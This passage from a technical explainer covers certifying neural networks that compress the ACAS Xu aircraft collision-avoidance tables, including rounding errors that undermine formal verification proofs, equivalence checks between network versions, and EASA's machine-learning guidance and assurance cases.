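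2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variation of the image that comes closest to changing class.
3. Add tiny random changes to that variation, keep those that bring it closer to another class, and stop when the running program gives the wrong answer.

They applied this to 64 images and five ways of running the same network, and found a counterexample in 82 of the 320 cases. The search succeeded for 8 of the 64 images with one program for graphics processors, and for 32 with another that runs faster but makes larger rounding errors. In 18 cases the third step wasn't needed, because the program already misclassified the image from the second step.

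CROWN, a forerunner of the α,β-CROWN verifier, calculates looser bounds, which left a safety margin. It reported no proofs for the darkened images it was tested on. But Jia and Rinard could also make CROWN give a wrong result by designing a network for the purpose. They exploited a difference that arises because verifiers often merge layers to save time, and so calculate with different numbers from the program that runs the network.

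### How many states are at risk

These inputs came from a deliberate search, and an aircraft will rarely be within a ten-millionth of a border between advisories. A table has so many grid points, however, that some may lie that close. An error of up to $\varepsilon$ in each score can change the advisory only where the action gap is at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose that 10% of the 120 million grid points have a gap of 0.5 or less, and that these gaps are evenly spread:

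| Largest change in a score | Gap at which the advisory may change | Grid points at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | up to 0.000002 | 48 |
| 0.01 | up to 0.02 | 480,000 |
| 0.1 | up to 0.2 | 4.8 million |

The first row matches the difference that ANITI measured between its training software and its code for aircraft computers. The second row is a realistic difference for scores stored in two bytes. Pruning can do more damage, as Julian and colleagues found with their large network. Proofs about the original network therefore don't carry over to a pruned network or one with reduced precision.

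Jia and Rinard warn that proving a slightly stronger property than necessary guarantees nothing unless someone has also proved a limit on the rounding errors. An example is checking input changes of up to 0.1 but claiming safety only up to 0.09999. A verifier can account for rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The result then holds only for programs whose errors stay within the limit the verifier used, so changing the mathematical library may invalidate it.

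Another remedy is to restrict the numbers in the network. If all the units' outputs are multiples of $s_0$ and all the weights are multiples of $s_1$, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. As long as

$$s_0 s_1 > 2E,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible rounding error in the sum, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. With steps of 1/64 for both, the multiples are 1/4096 apart, and any error below about 0.00012 disappears. The verifier and the aircraft computer then calculate exactly the same scores. The coarser numbers may make the network less accurate, but engineers can measure that loss before the network flies.

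### Checking that two networks are equivalent

If engineers have already analysed one version of a network, they can try to prove that the version on the aircraft behaves in the same way. Take a network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1, in which a turn leads COC by

$$f(x) = 1.37\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5.$$

Reduced precision rounds the weight to 1.4 and gives $g(x) = 1.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5$. An equivalence check looks for the largest difference between the two. Calculating separate bounds for each network doesn't help. The first ranges from −0.5 to 0.87 and the second from −0.5 to 0.9, so the difference could apparently be as large as 1.4. Subtracting matching parts of the networks first gives a much better bound:

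$$g(x) - f(x) = 0.03\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le 0.03$$

The leads are therefore almost equal, but the advisories differ for every $x$ between 0.357 and 0.365. At $x = 0.36$, for example, the original network's lead is −0.007 and the new network's is 0.004, so the original network's advisory is COC and the new network's is a turn.

A check for identical advisories over a continuous region will usually fail in this way, because even a tiny change in the weights moves the border. Engineers can require the same advisory only where the original lead is larger than the proven difference, here 0.03. They must then show separately that either advisory is acceptable in the narrow band around the border.

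Rounding the inputs to grid points makes this much easier. Engineers can run both versions at every grid point, or compare the final version directly with the table. If they run the final code on the aircraft computer itself, the comparison includes every rounding error. On the slowest board that Boniol and colleagues timed, a network took 514 microseconds per state. At that speed, 120 million grid points would take about 17 hours.

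### Why tracing requirements to code doesn't suit a network

Authorities have long relied on a different kind of evidence. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers break each requirement into more detailed ones and link these to the code and tests. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. For example, a rule against strong turns when vertical separation is large might correspond to one "if" statement.

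No single weight in a network corresponds to that rule. All of the roughly 13,000 weights in a published ACAS Xu network contribute to every score, and training sets them without reference to individual requirements. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute doesn't help either, because the program is a few loops that multiply and add, and a single test runs almost every line whether the weights are good or useless.

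Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, attributes the mismatch to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, says that breaking requirements down into more detailed ones may not fully describe learned behaviour.

A network that compresses a table is an easier case than most learned systems because the table already contains the correct answer at each grid point. Nobody can list the correct answer for every image of a runway. Engineers can check the network's overall behavior even though they still can't explain its individual weights.

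Researchers have fitted some learned systems into the conventional process. Christensen and colleagues mention a program that recognises runway signs and meets the requirements of assurance level C. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues consider standard methods insufficient for levels A and B, and a wrong collision avoidance advisory could be catastrophic.

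### What EASA's concept paper asks for

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them under human oversight (Level 2). It isn't binding, and following it doesn't guarantee approval, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

The concept paper adds "learning assurance" to the usual process. Applicants have to give evidence about the data and the training, then verify the network twice, first as the "trained model" that comes out of training and again as the "inference model" that runs on the target computer. Issue 02 treats the change from one to the other as a possible source of error.

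One EASA objective, LM-04, is to set a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA acknowledges that, for large networks, statistical theory often gives limits too loose to be useful.

In June 2026, EASA proposed Issue 03, which renumbers the objectives. This table uses the comparison by Christensen and colleagues, who expect details to change before the final version:

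| What the applicant should do | Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Give a limit on the error for new inputs | LM-04 | S-LM-06 and SU-LM-14 |
| Measure the trained model on test data | LM-09 | SU-LM-10 |
| Verify the trained model against its requirements | LM-10 | SU-LM-11 |
| Verify that the trained model is stable | LM-12 | SU-LM-12 |
| Verify that it is robust in adverse conditions | LM-13 | SU-LM-13 |
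| Confirm the limit from LM-04 on test data | LM-14 | SU-LM-14 |
| Confirm that these checks are complete | LM-16 | SUR-DA-14 |
| Verify that the inference model is stable and robust | IMP-09 and IMP-10 | SU-IMP-07 |
| Verify the inference model against its requirements | IMP-11 | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |
| Confirm that checks of the whole component are complete | IMP-12 | SURK-DA-15 |

The main change to these objectives is that Issue 03 splits LM-04 in two, so applicants would have to give a limit in advance and verify one afterwards. EASA (2026) also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge, and to "advanced automation" (Level 3), where a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

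ACAS Xu is meant for unmanned aircraft. Christensen and colleagues assume that a pilot first judges whether an advisory is safe to follow, but an unmanned aircraft that followed the advisories without supervision would probably count as Level 3, which Issue 02 doesn't cover.

### The rules are still proposals

Comments on Issue 03 were due by 12 August 2026, and in September EASA still listed it as a proposed issue. A separate project, RMT.0742, covers binding rules. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, use Issue 02 as the starting point.

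EASA published its first proposal for these rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It proposes general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or work with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date for this second proposal.

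The industry is also writing a standard, to be numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, that could supply more detailed methods. It comes from a joint working group of two standards organisations, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. EASA's 2024 concept paper mentions it as a possible source of methods for meeting the paper's objectives. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in 2026.

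Developers therefore know roughly what they have to show, but not which methods regulators will accept. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) reports that no regulatory guidelines yet specify the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

### An assurance case for ACAS Xu

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets its requirements. It divides a main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, built one for ACAS Xu, based on a draft of the joint standard. It concerns the combination of networks and safety net from *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. As Christensen and colleagues summarise it, the core of the argument is:

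1. The table is the formal specification of the system.
2. Formal verification and performance measurements provide evidence about how well the networks match the table.
3. The safety net corrects any remaining disagreement.
4. The combined system therefore makes the same decisions as the table, which amounts to checking it against all its requirements.

This argument has the advantage that an authority only has to accept the table, the comparison and the program that switches between the safety net and the networks, without having to understand the networks' weights.

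The evidence from 2021 does not fully support the fourth step. The proofs over boxes let the network differ from the table between grid points, and they covered only one speed for each aircraft. An authority could accept the same argument with a weaker conclusion, that the system only gives advice that the table gives at a surrounding grid point, but someone would then have to show that such advice is always safe.

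Gabreau and colleagues also caution that their case is based on their own interpretation of a draft standard, so parts of the case may have to change to fit the final version.

### Does comparison with the table meet the objectives?

Christensen and colleagues go further, arguing that a safety net built by comparing the network with the table at every grid point meets several EASA objectives "by construction", however good or bad the network is. Since the safety net corrects every error, the limit on errors that LM-04 requires is zero. They list all the Issue 02 objectives in the table above as fully or partly addressed.

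This argument is strong for the grid points. Ordinary tests estimate how often a network errs on untried inputs, but here every grid point has been tried. The claim still depends on several conditions.

**The table has to be the right specification.** Comparing the network with the table can't show that the table keeps aircraft apart. If the authority's requirement is to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), LM-10 and IMP-11 need separate evidence about the table, such as Jeannin and colleagues' safe regions.

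**The inputs have to be rounded to the nearest grid point.** Otherwise, the comparison doesn't cover the states between grid points. Even with rounding, it covers them only if the specification also uses the nearest entry. The horizontal ACAS Xu table does, according to Julian and colleagues, but Christensen and colleagues believe that the original interpolates. If so, a network with zero error at the grid points can still differ from the original in flight.

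**The grid has to cover real traffic.** HCAS uses a single speed for both aircraft, so the computer would have to treat all real traffic as flying at that speed or reject almost every encounter. The HCAS grid covers distances up to 56,000 feet, but the standard for ACAS Xu calls for surveillance of head-on traffic up to 14 nautical miles away (about 85,000 feet). VCAS covers climb and descent rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000 in the standard for ACAS Xa. Christensen and colleagues describe both systems as proofs of concept and don't claim they are ready for certification.

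The comparison has to use the final code, because the IMP objectives concern the network on the target computer. Christensen and colleagues timed their networks on a workstation, with and without its graphics processor. A safety net built from the results of one processor may miss errors that occur on another. Repeating the comparison on the aircraft computer would solve this problem.

Stability and robustness are harder to establish from the comparison. A stable system doesn't usually change its output sharply after a tiny change in its input. Suppose the HCAS table gives a turn at 13,000 feet and COC at 15,000 feet. The rounded system then switches at 14,000 feet, so a measurement error of one foot can change the advisory. The comparison wouldn't reveal this problem, because the output is correct at both grid points. Engineers would also have to compare neighbouring entries and decide which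 jumps are acceptable.

Robustness in adverse conditions raises a similar problem. A poor sensor can place the intruder at the wrong grid point, and the system will then give the correct advisory for that point rather than for the intruder's actual position. Christensen and colleagues accept that other parts of the aircraft must protect against states outside the grid, but sensor errors inside the grid also require such protection.

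The proposed Issue 03 weakens the claim about LM-04 because it splits that objective in two. S-LM-06 requires a limit in advance, and SU-LM-14 requires verifying a limit afterwards. Christensen and colleagues call the split an advantage because the comparison can meet SU-LM-14, but they concede that statistical limits remain too loose for S-LM-06. An applicant could argue that a planned comparison of every grid point guarantees an error of zero before training starts. That argument would need EASA's acceptance, because it replaces a prediction about the network with a promise to correct it.

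If these conditions were met, the comparison would be good evidence for LM-09, LM-10, LM-14 and IMP-11, provided that those objectives refer to agreement with the table. It would also make the training software less critical, because any training mistake that changed an advisory would show up as an entry in the safety net. The comparison program would need close scrutiny instead, since an error in it could leave wrong advisories uncorrected.

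### Has any such system been approved for flight?

None of the studies of ACAS Xu, HCAS or VCAS discussed so far reports that an authority has approved a decision table compressed into a neural network for flight. Bianco states that the versions of ACAS X on commercial aircraft use neural networks, but cites no supporting document, and the approval of ACAS Xa does not show whether a particular unit contains one. Werner wrote in January 2025 that aviation had no certification process for AI-based systems. EASA could still assess an individual project before its new rules are final, and it wrote Issue 02 partly to help with such cases.
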